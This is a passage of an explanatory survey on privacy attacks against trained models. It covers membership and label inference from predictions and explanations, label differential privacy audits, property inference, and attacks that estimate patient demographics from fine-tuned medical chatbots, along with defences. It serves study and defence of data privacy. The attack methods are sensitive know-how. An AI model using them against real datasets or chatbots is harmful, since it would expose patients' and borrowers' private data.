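| Readmission of diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | no |
| Adult (census records) | 85% | 85% | no |

The two failures at the bottom are the most relevant to a lender's table, since those data sets have two classes and relatively few columns. Neither model had overfitted much, and attacks that used the predictions or even the true labels failed too. The photographs differ because their gradients vary so much between images that the variation hides any sign of membership.

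Combining explanations with predictions worked no better than using the stronger of the two alone. So gradients may add little to the risk if a company has already published full score vectors, but they matter more if it has published only "approve" or "refuse".

Other kinds of explanation can reveal more about the training data. Some explain a prediction by naming the training rows that influenced it most, and Shokri and colleagues could recover almost the whole training set from such explanations when the data had many columns. Lenders may prefer to tell people what they would have to change to get a different decision. Oksuz and colleagues report that Pawelczyk and others used the size of the suggested change to infer whether a person was in the training data. On one set of home loan data, the attack identified 5.1% of the people who were in the training data while wrongly flagging 1%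 of those who were not. In several tests on census and diabetes data, it was close to guessing.

### What protection costs

Two of the explanation methods that Shokri and colleagues tested, LIME and SmoothGrad, revealed nothing their attacks could use. Both run the model on many altered copies of the input. LIME fits a small linear model to the outputs, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients. The LIME tests were small, using models trained on only 1,000 rows. The researchers also doubt that this resistance to attack is desirable. The altered copies often look unlike any real case, so the explanations may describe behaviour that never matters in practice. They argue that if the model has memorised someone's row, a faithful explanation should reflect that.

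Jagielski and colleagues made the teacher's scores more extreme before the student learned from them, which hides some of the detail in the smaller probabilities. Over the range they tested, this cut the share of members found by a factor of about four at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with little change in the student's accuracy. The adjustment protects only people whose data reach the public through the student, because anyone who has the adjusted scores can reverse it.

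*DeepLeak* (2026) tested ways of altering explanations so that they reveal less about membership. According to Oksuz and colleagues, it covered 15 explanation methods for image models and reduced leakage by between 46.5% and 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. The loss may not be as small for a decision tree fitted to a table of patient data. Oksuz and colleagues found no defence that worked well against every kind of attack.

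Differential privacy instead adds random noise during training, which mathematically guarantees that including or leaving out any one person barely changes the result. *Explanations Leak* (2026) warns that the noise can make both the predictions and the explanations worse, so developers have to balance privacy against the quality of each. An auditor could fit a surrogate this way, but the guarantee would cover only the surrogate's own use of each row. It wouldn't remove what the original model had already learned about a patient and passed on through its predictions for other people. To protect against that, the developer would have to train the original model with differential privacy.

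## Recovering the withheld labels from the predictions

Training pulls a model's predictions towards the outcome labels, so predictions on training inputs can reveal the labels even if the developer has deleted the label column. An auditor who knows the training method can calculate every label exactly for some methods, but for others, many different sets of labels would have produced the same predictions.

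### Solving for the labels

Several common regression methods are linear smoothers, which means that each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$\hat{y}=Hy$$

In the equation $\hat{y} = Hy$, $y$ is the list of $n$ labels, $\hat{y}$ is the list of $n$ predictions, and $H$ is an $n \times n$ matrix of weights. The weights depend on the inputs and the training method but not on the labels, so an auditor who knows the inputs and the method can compute $H$. If $H$ has an inverse, the labels are $H^{-1}\hat{y}$.

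Kernel ridge regression, which bases its predictions on how similar the rows are to each other, often has such an inverse. The matrix $K$ records the similarity of every pair of rows, and a penalty $\lambda$ shrinks the predictions towards zero to limit overfitting. Training gives

$$\hat{y}=K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. If $K$ has an inverse, the auditor can undo each step in turn:

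$$y=(K+\lambda I)K^{-1}\hat{y}=(I+\lambda K^{-1})\hat{y}$$

For example, a lender might train on two borrowers, one who repaid (1) and one who defaulted (0). Each has a similarity of 1 to themselves and 0.5 to the other, and the penalty is 1. The model's predictions are 0.467 and 0.133. An auditor who rounded them would conclude that both borrowers defaulted, but the formula gives

$$2.333\times0.467-0.667\times0.133\approx1$$
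$$-0.667\times0.467+2.333\times0.133\approx0$$

The auditor now has the labels. If the lender approves people who score above 0.5, the auditor can also see that the model is wrong about the first borrower.

In this example the auditor can work out the penalty, because 1 is the only positive value that makes both labels come out as 0 or 1. The auditor still needs to know how the developer measured similarity.

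Rounding is a bigger obstacle. The formula multiplies the error along each eigenvector of $K$ by $1+\lambda/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the corresponding eigenvalue. When some rows are nearly alike, $K$ has eigenvalues close to zero. With $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=0.001$, a rounding error of 0.0005 grows to about 0.5, which is enough to make a default look like a repayment. If two rows are exactly alike, $K$ has no inverse, and the auditor can at best find the sum of their two labels.

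### What least squares throws away

Ordinary least squares fits a weighted sum of the input columns with no penalty. When there are fewer columns than rows, $H$ has no inverse. It is a projection that keeps the part of the labels the columns can reproduce and discards the rest (the residuals).

Suppose there is one column, with values of 1 and 2, and no intercept. The fitted slope is

$$\frac{1\times y_1+2\times y_2}{1^2+2^2}$$

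| Labels | Slope | Predictions | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |
| (3, 1) | 1 | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| (5, 0) | 1 | (1, 2) | (4, −2) |

All three sets of labels give the same predictions, so the labels are not identified.

An auditor who knew that each label was 0 or 1 could identify both labels, since the four possible pairs give four different slopes. This doesn't work for a realistic table. A model with 30 columns has 30 coefficients, which together can take about $10^{180}$ values if each is known to six digits. For 10,000 borrowers there are about $10^{3010}$ possible sets of yes-or-no labels, so a huge number of them must share the same coefficients.

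Predictions from more models help the auditor recover the labels. A second regression, trained on the same labels but with inputs of 2 and 1, has a slope of 1.4 if the labels are (3, 1). If the developer also supplies that model's predictions, the auditor has two equations, $y_1+2y_2=5$ and $2y_1+y_2=7$, and only (3, 1) solves both. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) uses this idea to recover a secret column from the results of several regressions, even when the results contain some noise.

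The same paper covers logistic regression, where the equations have a useful consequence for an auditor. Without a penalty, training stops when

$$X^\top y=X^\top p$$

where $X$ holds the input columns and $p$ the predicted probabilities. If the model has an intercept, one of these equations makes the average prediction equal to the share of borrowers who repaid. If it also has a column for group, the same is true within each group. The auditor would learn each group's repayment rate without learning what any particular person did.

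Predictions from before and after a deletion can reveal one person's label. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) starts from the fact that deleting a row tends to move its prediction away from its label. The attack therefore takes the original prediction $\hat{y}$ and the later one $\hat{y}'$, and moves further in the direction from $\hat{y}'$ to $\hat{y}$. The paper tests this on linear regressions with housing and diabetes data, using a fixed step size. For least squares, the exact step follows from the inputs:

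$$y=\hat{y}+\frac{1-h}{h}(\hat{y}-\hat{y}')$$

where $h$ is the weight that the row's own label has in its prediction. In the example with labels (3, 1), the first row has $h=0.2$. Its prediction is 1 before the deletion and 0.5 after it, so the formula gives $1+4\times0.5=3$, which is correct. An auditor who asks for both sets of predictions to check that a hospital has removed a patient's data could therefore learn that patient's diagnosis.

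Attackers with more access can recover more than the label. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) shows how to calculate an unknown row of the training data for a linear, ridge or logistic regression from the model's weights and all the other rows.

### Networks that fit every label

Neural networks generally have no such formula, but a large network can often fit every training label. The auditor can then take each predicted class as the label. Wu, Zhou and colleagues call this the "simple prediction attack" in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (2022). The share of labels it gets right is the model's accuracy on its training rows.

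That share ranged from 64% to 100% for the models that Shokri and colleagues attacked. An auditor with only the prediction table can't tell how high it is.

As with EMA, labels copied from the predictions are useless for finding the model's mistakes. Solving the kernel equations avoids this problem because it can return a label that contradicts the prediction.

### Hiding labels with noise

Developers who worry about exposing labels can train with label differential privacy, which limits how much any one label can affect the result. A training method $M$ satisfies it if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single label, and any set of results $S$,

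$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. The definition treats the inputs as public. In the standard example, an advertising company may know which advert a person saw, and the secret is whether they clicked.

The simplest method is randomised response, which flips each yes-or-no label with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ before training. It flips about 2% of the labels at $\varepsilon=4$, 27% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 47.5% at $\varepsilon=0.1$. In *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021) got more accurate results for the same $\varepsilon$ by using prior information about which labels are likely.

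### Auditing the labels without touching the training

A mistake in the code can break a privacy guarantee, so auditors attack the finished model to see how much it reveals. Most earlier audits required changes to the training data, such as adding rows with random labels. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, describe an audit that leaves the training alone. It works as a game:

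1. The developer trains the target model as usual.
2. A reference model, trained on separate data from a similar source, gives class probabilities for each of the target's training rows. The auditor draws a proxy label at random from those probabilities.
3. A coin toss for each row decides whether the attacker sees the training label or the proxy label.
4. The attacker guesses which kind of label it is, and can skip rows.

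Guessing at random would be right half the time. To do better, the attacker gives each row a score,

$$s=\bigl(M(x)_y-M'(x)_y\bigr)\bigl(1-M'(x)_y\bigr)^2$$

where $M(x)_y$ and $M'(x)_y$ are the probabilities that the target and reference models give to the label $y$ that the attacker sees. A high positive score suggests a training label and a strongly negative one suggests a proxy. The second factor favours labels that the reference model finds surprising, because a proxy is unlikely to match the training label there.

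Suppose the target gives a borrower a 90% chance of default and the reference model gives 30%. The score is $0.6\times0.7^2=0.29$ if the attacker sees "default" and $-0.6\times0.3^2=-0.05$ if the attacker sees "repaid". The attacker would probably guess after seeing "default" and skip the borrower after seeing "repaid".

The number of correct guesses gives a lower limit on $\varepsilon$. In the simplest version, with $\delta=0$, an attacker can be right at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time on average. If an attacker gets 900 of 1,000 guesses right, the odds are 9 to 1, which suggests an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\ln 9\approx2.2$, or about 2.0 after allowing for chance at 95% confidence. Kalemaj and colleagues use a more refined calculation, in which they test a family of possible guarantees and report the strongest one that the number of correct guesses doesn't rule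 out.

### What the label audit found

Kalemaj and colleagues tested models of CIFAR-10 photographs and of clicks on adverts in data from Criteo, an advertising company. For the photographs, they trained the reference model on one half of the training images and the target on the other. For the adverts, they used one day's data for the reference model and the next day's for the target. The attacker played the game on 10,000 photographs and 200,000 adverts. The ranges cover four training methods for the photographs and up to five for the adverts:

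| Stated $\varepsilon$ | Measured $\varepsilon$, photographs | Measured $\varepsilon$, advert clicks |
|---|---|---|
| no protection | 2.13 to 2.53 | 1.31 to 1.60 |
| 10 | 1.86 to 2.22 | |
| 8 | | 1.26 to 1.48 |
| 4 | | 1.04 to 1.28 |
| 2 | | 0.52 to 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.43 to 0.90 | 0.34 to 0.61 |
| 0.1 | | 0.06 |

No measured value exceeds the stated one, so the audit found no broken guarantee. But the audit barely distinguishes the advert models with an $\varepsilon$ of 8 from those with no protection, whose true $\varepsilon$ has no limit. A low measured value therefore doesn't show that a model is safe. Kalemaj and colleagues attribute the gap between measured and stated values partly to the attacker, who sees only the finished model's outputs, and partly to loose mathematical bounds. When they audited randomised response on artificial data, the measured values were close to the stated ones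 for $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 4.

The audit can also overstate leakage. It assumes that the attacker can't tell proxy labels from real ones without the target model. The unprotected photograph models correctly classified roughly 90% to 92% of new images, and a reference model of similar quality would draw a wrong proxy label for perhaps one photograph in ten. The target might detect some of those errors because it classifies frogs and lorries well, even if it has memorised nothing, and the audit would count this as leakage.

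The mathematics can allow for a gap between the proxy labels and the real ones, but in the tests on artificial data, allowing for a difference of 0.01 in the label probabilities reduced the measured $\varepsilon$ to almost zero. The main results assume no gap. Some reassurance comes from a membership inference attack, which uses no proxy labels and gave similar results on both data sets.

In a third test, on tweet sentiment, the label audit measured an $\varepsilon$ of 2.34 for an unprotected model. One membership attack measured 2.52 and another only 0.72, so the choice of attack can matter more than whether the audit targets labels or membership.

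The attacker in this game has an easier task than an auditor with a prediction table. The attacker sees a candidate label for each row and only has to judge whether it is real, while the auditor has to produce the label. The auditor could borrow the attacker's use of a reference model. If the reference model gives someone a 30% chance of default and the audited model gives 90%, the audited model may well have been trained on a default label for that person. But the auditor would need labelled data from a similar source to train the reference model, and couldn't check the resulting guesses.

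### Is an inferred label a leaked label?

Protecting the labels during training doesn't stop people from inferring them. Wu and colleagues ran the simple prediction attack on models trained with label differential privacy. One CIFAR-10 model's predictions matched 86.9% of its training labels, even though it was trained with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, which is very strong protection.

They also proved that no value of $\varepsilon$ above zero can guarantee a limit on the attack's accuracy. Their proof uses data in which the input determines the label. For example, suppose 10,000 borrowers in group A all repaid and 10,000 in group B all defaulted. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, randomised response flips 47.5% of the labels, but about 5,250 labels in group A will still be "repaid". The chance that flipped labels outnumber correct ones in a group is less than one in a million, so a model that learns each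 group's majority label will almost certainly predict every borrower's true label.

*On the Pitfalls of Label Differential Privacy*, a workshop paper from 2021, had already drawn a pessimistic conclusion from this kind of attack. According to *On the Pitfalls of Label Differential Privacy*, the guarantee is strong only where no good classifier exists. Wu and colleagues think that raw accuracy is the wrong measure. They compare the attacker with someone who knows how inputs relate to labels in general but has seen nothing that depends on the training labels. With $\delta=0$, label differential privacy limits the attacker's advantage over this person to

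$$1-\frac{2}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

This limit is 5 percentage points at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 46 at $\varepsilon=1$. For the CIFAR-10 model, at least 82 of the 86.9 points must therefore have been available without its training labels. In the Criteo data, predicting that nobody clicks is right about 97% of the time and reveals nothing about any individual. When Wu and colleagues gave the rare clicks more weight, the attack did worse than their estimate of this baseline for models with an $\varepsilon$ of 2 or less.

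Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) defend the same principle in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, as part of a dispute over the United States census. If studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, anyone who learns that a man smokes can infer that he has a higher risk. The studies did not violate his privacy, since they would have reached the same result without his data.

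Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2023), in *Label Differential Privacy and Private Training Data Release*, object that the inputs are often not public. They describe a hospital that wants to share X-rays for a competition to diagnose a sensitive illness. Patients are unlikely to accept a release that lets outsiders work out who is ill, whether from the labels or from the X-rays. Their stricter definition counts whatever the released inputs reveal about the label. They prove that this definition prevents label inference and that a large class of methods that add noise only to the labels can't satisfy it in general. Their method replaces some real examples with realistic synthetic ones.

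This objection applies to a prediction table because it contains both the inputs and the predictions. An auditor with no medical training could read a patient's diagnosis off the model's prediction, even if they could not make that diagnosis from the X-ray. Wu and colleagues' measure is better for deciding whether the training method leaked labels. But the patient's concern is how accurately someone could infer the diagnosis from everything in the table, so that accuracy is the better measure for deciding whether to release it.

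The size of the leak also depends on how predictable each label was beforehand. *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024) calculates the exact advantage an attacker gains from seeing a label after randomised response. At $\varepsilon=1$, the noisy label is right 73% of the time. For someone whose inputs suggest a 40% chance of clicking, the attacker's accuracy rises from 60% to 73%. For someone with a 3% chance, the attacker should guess "no click" whatever the noisy label is, so accuracy doesn't change. On one data set in the experiments, the average advantage was 0.00095, compared with the general limit of 0.46.

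An average can hide a change in what the attacker believes. A noisy "click" label raises the second person's probability of having clicked from 3% to about 8%, but the attacker's best guess is still "no click". The 2024 paper therefore also measures the change in the odds. This measure shows a weakness in publishing only the number of clicks in each small group. If nobody in a group of eight clicked, the total reveals all eight labels.

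Researchers are still studying what should count as a leak. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines attempts to remove patients' treatment history from the numerical summaries that AI models make of chest X-rays. A patient's diagnosis is itself evidence about their treatment, and the paper finds that audits that ignore this connection treat permitted inferences as leaks.

### Contaminated inputs, with the outcomes supplied

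Even with outcome labels, an auditor can't answer every question about a model. In *A prior-free blind detection of information leakage from model predictions*, Jacobs (2026) asks what an auditor can learn from predictions and outcomes about a different kind of leak, in which the model's inputs contain information that would not have been available at prediction time. For example, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of medical AI studies, found that many models use the same kidney tests that help doctors define the disease. Such a model can score very well without being able to predict the disease early.

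Jacobs proves that some leaks can't be detected from predictions and outcomes alone. Suppose one hospital's model uses a useful blood test, while another's uses hospital visits that happened after the prediction date. Both models give 30% of patients a 40% risk and everyone else a 10% risk, and in both cases these risks match the observed rates. Any statistic calculated from the predictions and outcomes will be the same for the two models. To detect the leak, an auditor would need outside evidence of how well a model without the leak could predict.

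A leak that almost reveals the outcome is easier to find, because nearly all the patients at the top of the risk ranking then develop the disease. If even the patients at highest risk had only a 70% chance of developing it, the probability that the top 50 would all do so is about one in 56 million. Jacobs's test checks for a sustained run of such cases and requires no outside estimate of how well a model without a leak could perform. It does assume that no patients are naturally almost certain to develop the disease. A leak that makes the predicted risks too high or too low is also detectable, because the predictions then don't match the outcome rates.

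Jacobs tested the method on UK Biobank, a health database of about half a million British volunteers, by leaking known amounts of information about patients' other illnesses into the model. The smallest leak the method could detect corresponded to a change of about 0.007 in c\*, the study's performance measure. According to Jacobs, leaks too small to detect were also too small to change the study's conclusions. The 0.007 figure applies only to the group of people and the outcome tested.

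On training rows, memorisation can look like a leak. The lender's model that memorised coin-toss labels would rank everyone labelled "repaid" above everyone labelled "defaulted", which is the pattern Jacobs's test detects, even if none of its inputs leaked the outcome. To tell memorisation from a leak, the auditor would again need predictions and outcomes for people the model didn't train on.

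## Property inference: from group shares to a medical chatbot's patients

Property inference estimates a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of women, from a model's behaviour. Suri and Evans (2021) point out in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* that anyone who holds the training data can find such facts by inspecting it. An auditor with a prediction table therefore needs the method only if the table lacks the relevant column or the developer withheld some rows.

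An auditor may be able to estimate a group's share of a table without the model's predictions, even if the column recording group membership is missing. Suppose a table covers 500 nurses and 500 engineers but doesn't give their sex. If women make up 90% of nurses and 20% of engineers nationally, the auditor can expect about 550 women in the table. The estimate would be wrong if the developer's nurses were unusual, for example because they all came from military hospitals.

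The outcome column is always missing, but for some logistic regressions the average prediction reveals its average, as the previous section explained.

Rows that the developer kept back are a harder problem. If the developer trained on 10,000 people's records and handed over 9,000, counting those 9,000 doesn't show who the other 1,000 people were. Any evidence about them has to come from their effect on the model.

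### Reading a share from a model's outputs

The usual method goes back to Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013), in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, who built a "meta-classifier", a model that classifies other models. They suggested that a company could use it to acquire a competitor's trade secrets. To estimate the share of women, an investigator would:

1. Build many data sets with known shares, such as 30% women in half of them and 50% in the rest.
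2. Train a shadow model on each one, using the developer's method.
3. Record the same set of measurements for every shadow model.
4. Train the meta-classifier to predict the share from those measurements.
5. Take the same measurements of the audited model and give them to the meta-classifier.

Early versions used the model's weights as the measurements. Neural networks made this difficult because swapping two neurons in a layer rearranges the weights without changing what the network does. Researchers then designed meta-classifiers that ignore the order of the neurons, but to train one, Suri and Evans needed 800 shadow models for each share.

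The attack in *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) used only the models' outputs. It ran every model on the same list of records and joined each model's score vectors into one. For example, 200 records and two classes would give 400 scores per model. One prediction contains too little information about the training data, but hundreds together can be enough. The attack needed 100 shadow models and fewer than 1,000 queries.

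The attack often worked even when the developer had removed the sensitive column before training. Suppose a model predicts education from income, and income depends on both skill and occupation. If men and women tend to have different occupations, the relationship between income and education depends on the share of women in the data. The model learns this relationship even if sex is not one of its inputs.

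An auditor who can't make queries could use the rows of the prediction table as the fixed list of records. Zhang and colleagues also studied a situation much like that of the auditor with 9,000 of 10,000 rows. Two banks train a model on their pooled data, and one wants to learn about the other's customers. That bank trains each shadow model on its own rows plus a sample with a known share of women. It can do this because it knows the outcomes for its own rows. An auditor without outcome labels can't train shadow models on the 9,000 rows in the same way.

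### An audit for missing groups

Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022) used property inference as a fairness audit in *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*. They wanted to help journalists and researchers show, without a company's cooperation, that the company had trained a model on too few people from some group.

They describe the audit as a game. A coin toss decides whether the company trains on data with the proper mix of groups, such as half men and half women, or on data that under-represents one group. Within each group, the inputs and outcomes follow the same pattern in both cases. The auditor can query the finished model and knows the proper mix, the training method and the size of the training set. The auditor wins by correctly guessing which data the company used.

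The auditor trains a shadow model on properly mixed data and then an "attack model" that tries to tell the audited model from the shadow model by how accurate each is on a batch of labelled queries. One might expect the attack model's overall success to reveal a skewed training set, but it can miss one entirely. Suppose an overfitted model is right about 95% of people who closely resemble someone in its training data and 75% of everyone else. The company trained only on group A, so 60% of group A and 20% of group B have a close match. For a shadow model trained on both groups, 40% of each group have one. The accuracies are then:

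| | Audited model | Shadow model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 87% | 83% |
| Group B | 79% | 83% |
| Both groups equally | 83% | 83% |

The models have the same overall accuracy, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. Suppose the attack model outputs "audited" whenever a prediction is correct. If half the queries go to each model, the attack model is right 52% of the time for group A and 48% for group B. The audit measures that gap between the groups, which grows when the attack model classifies many predictions together.

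Chance differences between training sets can also produce a gap. To measure how large a gap chance alone can produce, the auditor runs a control experiment many times, replacing the audited model with a second model trained on properly mixed data. Juarez and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of the control gaps exceeded it, which means the audit would wrongly flag one in ten properly trained models.

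The audit's AUC, here its chance of ranking a skewed model above a proper one, was between 80% and 100% when the training data left out a group completely. Two of the tasks also covered milder cases. One model predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin for white and Asian patients, and the other predicted the incomes of men and women in California. The larger group in each case was white patients or men:

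| Larger group's share of training data | AUC, drug doses | Skewed models caught, drug doses | AUC, incomes | Skewed models caught, incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| 90% | 92% | 82% | 90% | 80% |
| 80% | 63% | 38% | 71% | 41% |
| 70% | 58% | 24% | 59% | 24% |
| 60% | 49% | 12% | 50% | 15% |

The audit can therefore find a group that is nearly absent, but at a 60% skew it does no better than guessing. A company that trained on twice as many men as women would usually pass. Failing isn't conclusive either. If one company in ten had a 90% skew in its income data and the rest had none, the audit would flag 80% of the skewed models and 10% of the others, so only 47% of the flagged models would be skewed.

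Juarez and colleagues compared their audit with a naive one based only on whether the model is less accurate for one group. The naive audit did better on one collection of faces, with an AUC of nearly 100% against 80% for theirs. On incomes, it did far worse than guessing. With 90% men in the training data, the model was still slightly more accurate for women, and the naive audit's AUC was 11%. Women's incomes were apparently easier to predict, so a gap in accuracy was a poor guide to which group was underrepresented.

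The training method also matters. On a version of the income task, the AUC was 89% for boosted trees but 43% for a single shallow decision tree, which had not overfitted. In another test, the researchers changed the source of the face photographs but kept the balance of young and old people the same. The audit flagged only 8% of those models, so it seems to respond to missing groups rather than to any change in the data.

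### What the audit would use instead of outcomes

The attack model uses only accuracy, or squared error for the drug doses, so the audit needs outcome labels as well as queries. As with EMA, the predicted classes can't replace the outcome labels.

A version without labels would have to compare the predictions themselves. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) does this with the KL divergence from the section on student models, putting a shadow model in the teacher's place and the audited model in the student's. Suppose the audited model gives an applicant a 60% chance of repayment. A shadow model trained on 50% women gives 58%, and one trained on 20% women gives 75%. The divergences are 0.0008 and 0.050, so this applicant's record suggests that the audited model was trained on 50% women. The attack averages the divergences over many records, compares pairs of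 shadow models in this way and takes a vote across the pairs.

Suri and colleagues tested the attack on models that predict income from census records. When it had to tell whether the training data was 50% or 20% women, it was right 90% of the time. The best attack that uses the model's weights was right 79% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues' output-based method was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The weights must contain at least as much information as the outputs, but that information is much harder for a meta-classifier to extract.

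They also express the result as an equivalent number of records drawn from the training data. For the 90% result, a mathematical bound puts this number at 2.1 or more. Someone who drew records at random and counted the women would need about 15 to be right as often. By either measure, the attack reveals much less about the share of women than a modest random sample of rows with the sex column would.

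Across all the shares compared with 50%, the attack was right 82.5% of the time on average. Its accuracy fell only to 77.3% when it used just the predicted class, treating each class as a probability of 99% or 1%. With five shadow models for each share instead of 50, its accuracy was 73%. It fell further, to 57%, when the shadow models were linear but the audited model was a small neural network.

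The investigator can run the attack without outcomes for the records being compared, but still needs labelled data from a similar source to train the shadow models. Unlike the audited models in these tests, which had not trained on the comparison records, the model behind a prediction table has trained on every row, so each prediction may be pulled towards that row's own outcome. The shadow models' predictions would not be pulled in this way, so they could differ from the audited model's for reasons unrelated to the share of women.

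Memorisation seems to weaken this label-free attack more generally. On face photographs, the attack's accuracy rose early in training and fell once the models began to overfit. Juarez and colleagues' audit relies on overfitting, so the attack would not be a straightforward replacement for the audit.

Developers can defend against the attack too. Training with differential privacy, which adds random noise, reduced the attack's average accuracy on the census models from 82.5% to 69.3%. But accuracy rose to 86.4% when the shadow models used the same noise, which is possible when companies publish their privacy settings, as they often do. Balancing the data before training worked better and brought the average below 57%. If a developer balances the data by removing men until the numbers are equal, an auditor looking for missing women has little reason to object, since the model did train on a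 balanced set.

### The patients behind a medical chatbot

A language model can write new text that resembles its training data, which gives investigators another way to estimate what share of that data has a given property. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* using ChatDoctor, a collection of conversations between patients and doctors. They fine-tuned (further trained) three existing language models on these conversations.

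The researchers fine-tuned the language models in two ways. In "chat completion", the model learns to predict the whole conversation, including what the patient writes. In "question answering", it learns only to produce the doctor's reply to a given question. For each method, they fine-tuned nine copies of each language model on 6,500 conversations, of which 30%, 50% or 70% came from female patients.

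The simpler attack needs only queries. The investigator starts a conversation with a line such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and lets the model continue as the patient. The investigator collects 2,000 continuations for each of three opening lines, uses another AI model, GPT-4o, to label each patient as male or female, and counts the labels. GPT-4o's labels matched human judgement on all 100 training conversations that the researchers checked.

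In the other attack, the investigator fine-tunes at least 35 shadow models on data that is between 20% and 80% women, generates text from each, and finds words whose frequency changes with the share of women. For one model trained on whole conversations, the most useful words included "his", "her" and "female". A meta-model then estimates the share from the frequencies of those words. The attack requires labelled conversations from a similar source and knowledge of how the developer fine-tuned the model.

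Huang and colleagues compared these attacks with two others. One asks the model what percentage of its training patients were women. The other uses shadow models but measures perplexity, or how well each model predicts conversations with men and with women. The table shows the average error in percentage points across the three true shares. The last row shows the error from always answering 50%.

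| Attack | Llama-1, chat | Pythia, chat | Llama-3, chat | Llama-1, Q&A | Pythia, Q&A | Llama-3, Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting generated patients | 2.6 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 17.8 | 26.8 | 14.5 |
| Word frequencies | 3.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 | 8.8 |
| Perplexity | 18.3 | 7.9 | 14.6 | 20.7 | 19.8 | 19.1 |
| Asking the model | 16.4 | no answer | 12.7 | 15.3 | no answer | 13.0 |
| Always answering 50% | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

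Counting worked very well on the models that had learned whole conversations. For Llama-3, even 500 generated patients brought the error below two percentage points. Asking the model directly was about as accurate as always answering 50%.

Counting was less accurate than that for the question-answering models, probably because patients mostly reveal their sex in their own messages, which those models were never trained to write. Before any fine-tuning, between 63% and 68% of the patients the three models generated were women. When the true share of women was 30%, the count for Llama-1 was wrong by 36.5 points, which suggests an estimate of about 66%. When the true share was 70%, it was wrong by only 1.5 points. The attack appears to have measured the share of women the original model already generated, which happened to be close to the true share in the second case.

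Word frequencies did better on the question-answering models, but this depended on knowing which language model the developer had started from. When the researchers used Llama-3 shadow models to attack Llama-1, the errors at true shares of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 percentage points to about 20, which is no better than always answering 50%.

The researchers also estimated how many patients were asking about particular conditions, by counting them in text from models fine-tuned on 50,000 conversations. For Llama-3 the results were:

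| Condition | True share | Error, chat | Error, Q&A | Error without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 5.1% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Digestive disorders | 12.7% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Childbirth | 10.6% | 4.6 | 7.7 | 10.3 |

The last column shows the error from counting patients invented by the original model, which had not been trained on these conversations. Fine-tuning clearly revealed information about all three conditions. The estimates also worked for question-answering models, probably because doctors' replies mention the condition. Childbirth was the hardest to estimate, and the researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model less likely to mention it.

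An auditor with a fixed table can't use the counting attack, because the attack requires the model to write new text. If the table contains the patients' messages, the auditor can count the women from those instead. The experiments are more relevant to outsiders who can use a chatbot but have none of its training data.

### Teaching the chatbot to hide the share

In June 2026, Huang, Yadav and colleagues, much the same team, proposed a defence in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*. They train the finished chatbot a little further, until about half the patients it invents are women, whatever the true share was. The developer doesn't need the original data or a new round of fine-tuning.

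They adapted two standard techniques for adjusting a language model's behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of texts to make it more likely to write the preferred one. If too few of the model's texts are about women, the preferred text in each pair is about a woman. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write a batch of texts and rewards those about whichever sex is too rare, repeating this with new batches until the share of each sex is within three percentage points of the target.

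For comparison, the team also tried balancing the data before fine-tuning, and changing the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words. These are the results for Llama-1 models that had learned whole conversations. Quality is a score for how closely the chatbot's answers match those of real doctors.

| Defence | Error of counting attack | Error of word-frequency attack | Quality |
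|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
| Balancing the data first | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 |
| Temperature | 9.2 | 28.9 | 0.802 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |

Always answering 50% would again give an error of about 13 points, so DPO and GRPO made the counting attack useless without making the chatbot worse. But the word-frequency attack still came within 7 or 8 points of the true share. Balancing the data first stopped both attacks without reducing quality here. On a second data set, of medical calculations, balancing reduced accuracy from 37% to 35%, while DPO and GRPO left it almost unchanged. But there was little to protect in that data set, because the share was always 3%, 5% or 7%, and without any defence the counting attack was off by 1.0 point, compared with 1.3 for always answering 5%.

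The protection also weakened when the attacker used opening lines that were not in the defence training. With four new opening lines, the counting attack's average error was 11.7 points with DPO and 7.6 with GRPO, compared with 4.2 without a defence. The frequency of "her" still followed the true share of women almost as closely as before. An attacker who knew about the defence could also apply it to the shadow models, an approach that worked against differential privacy in the census tests.

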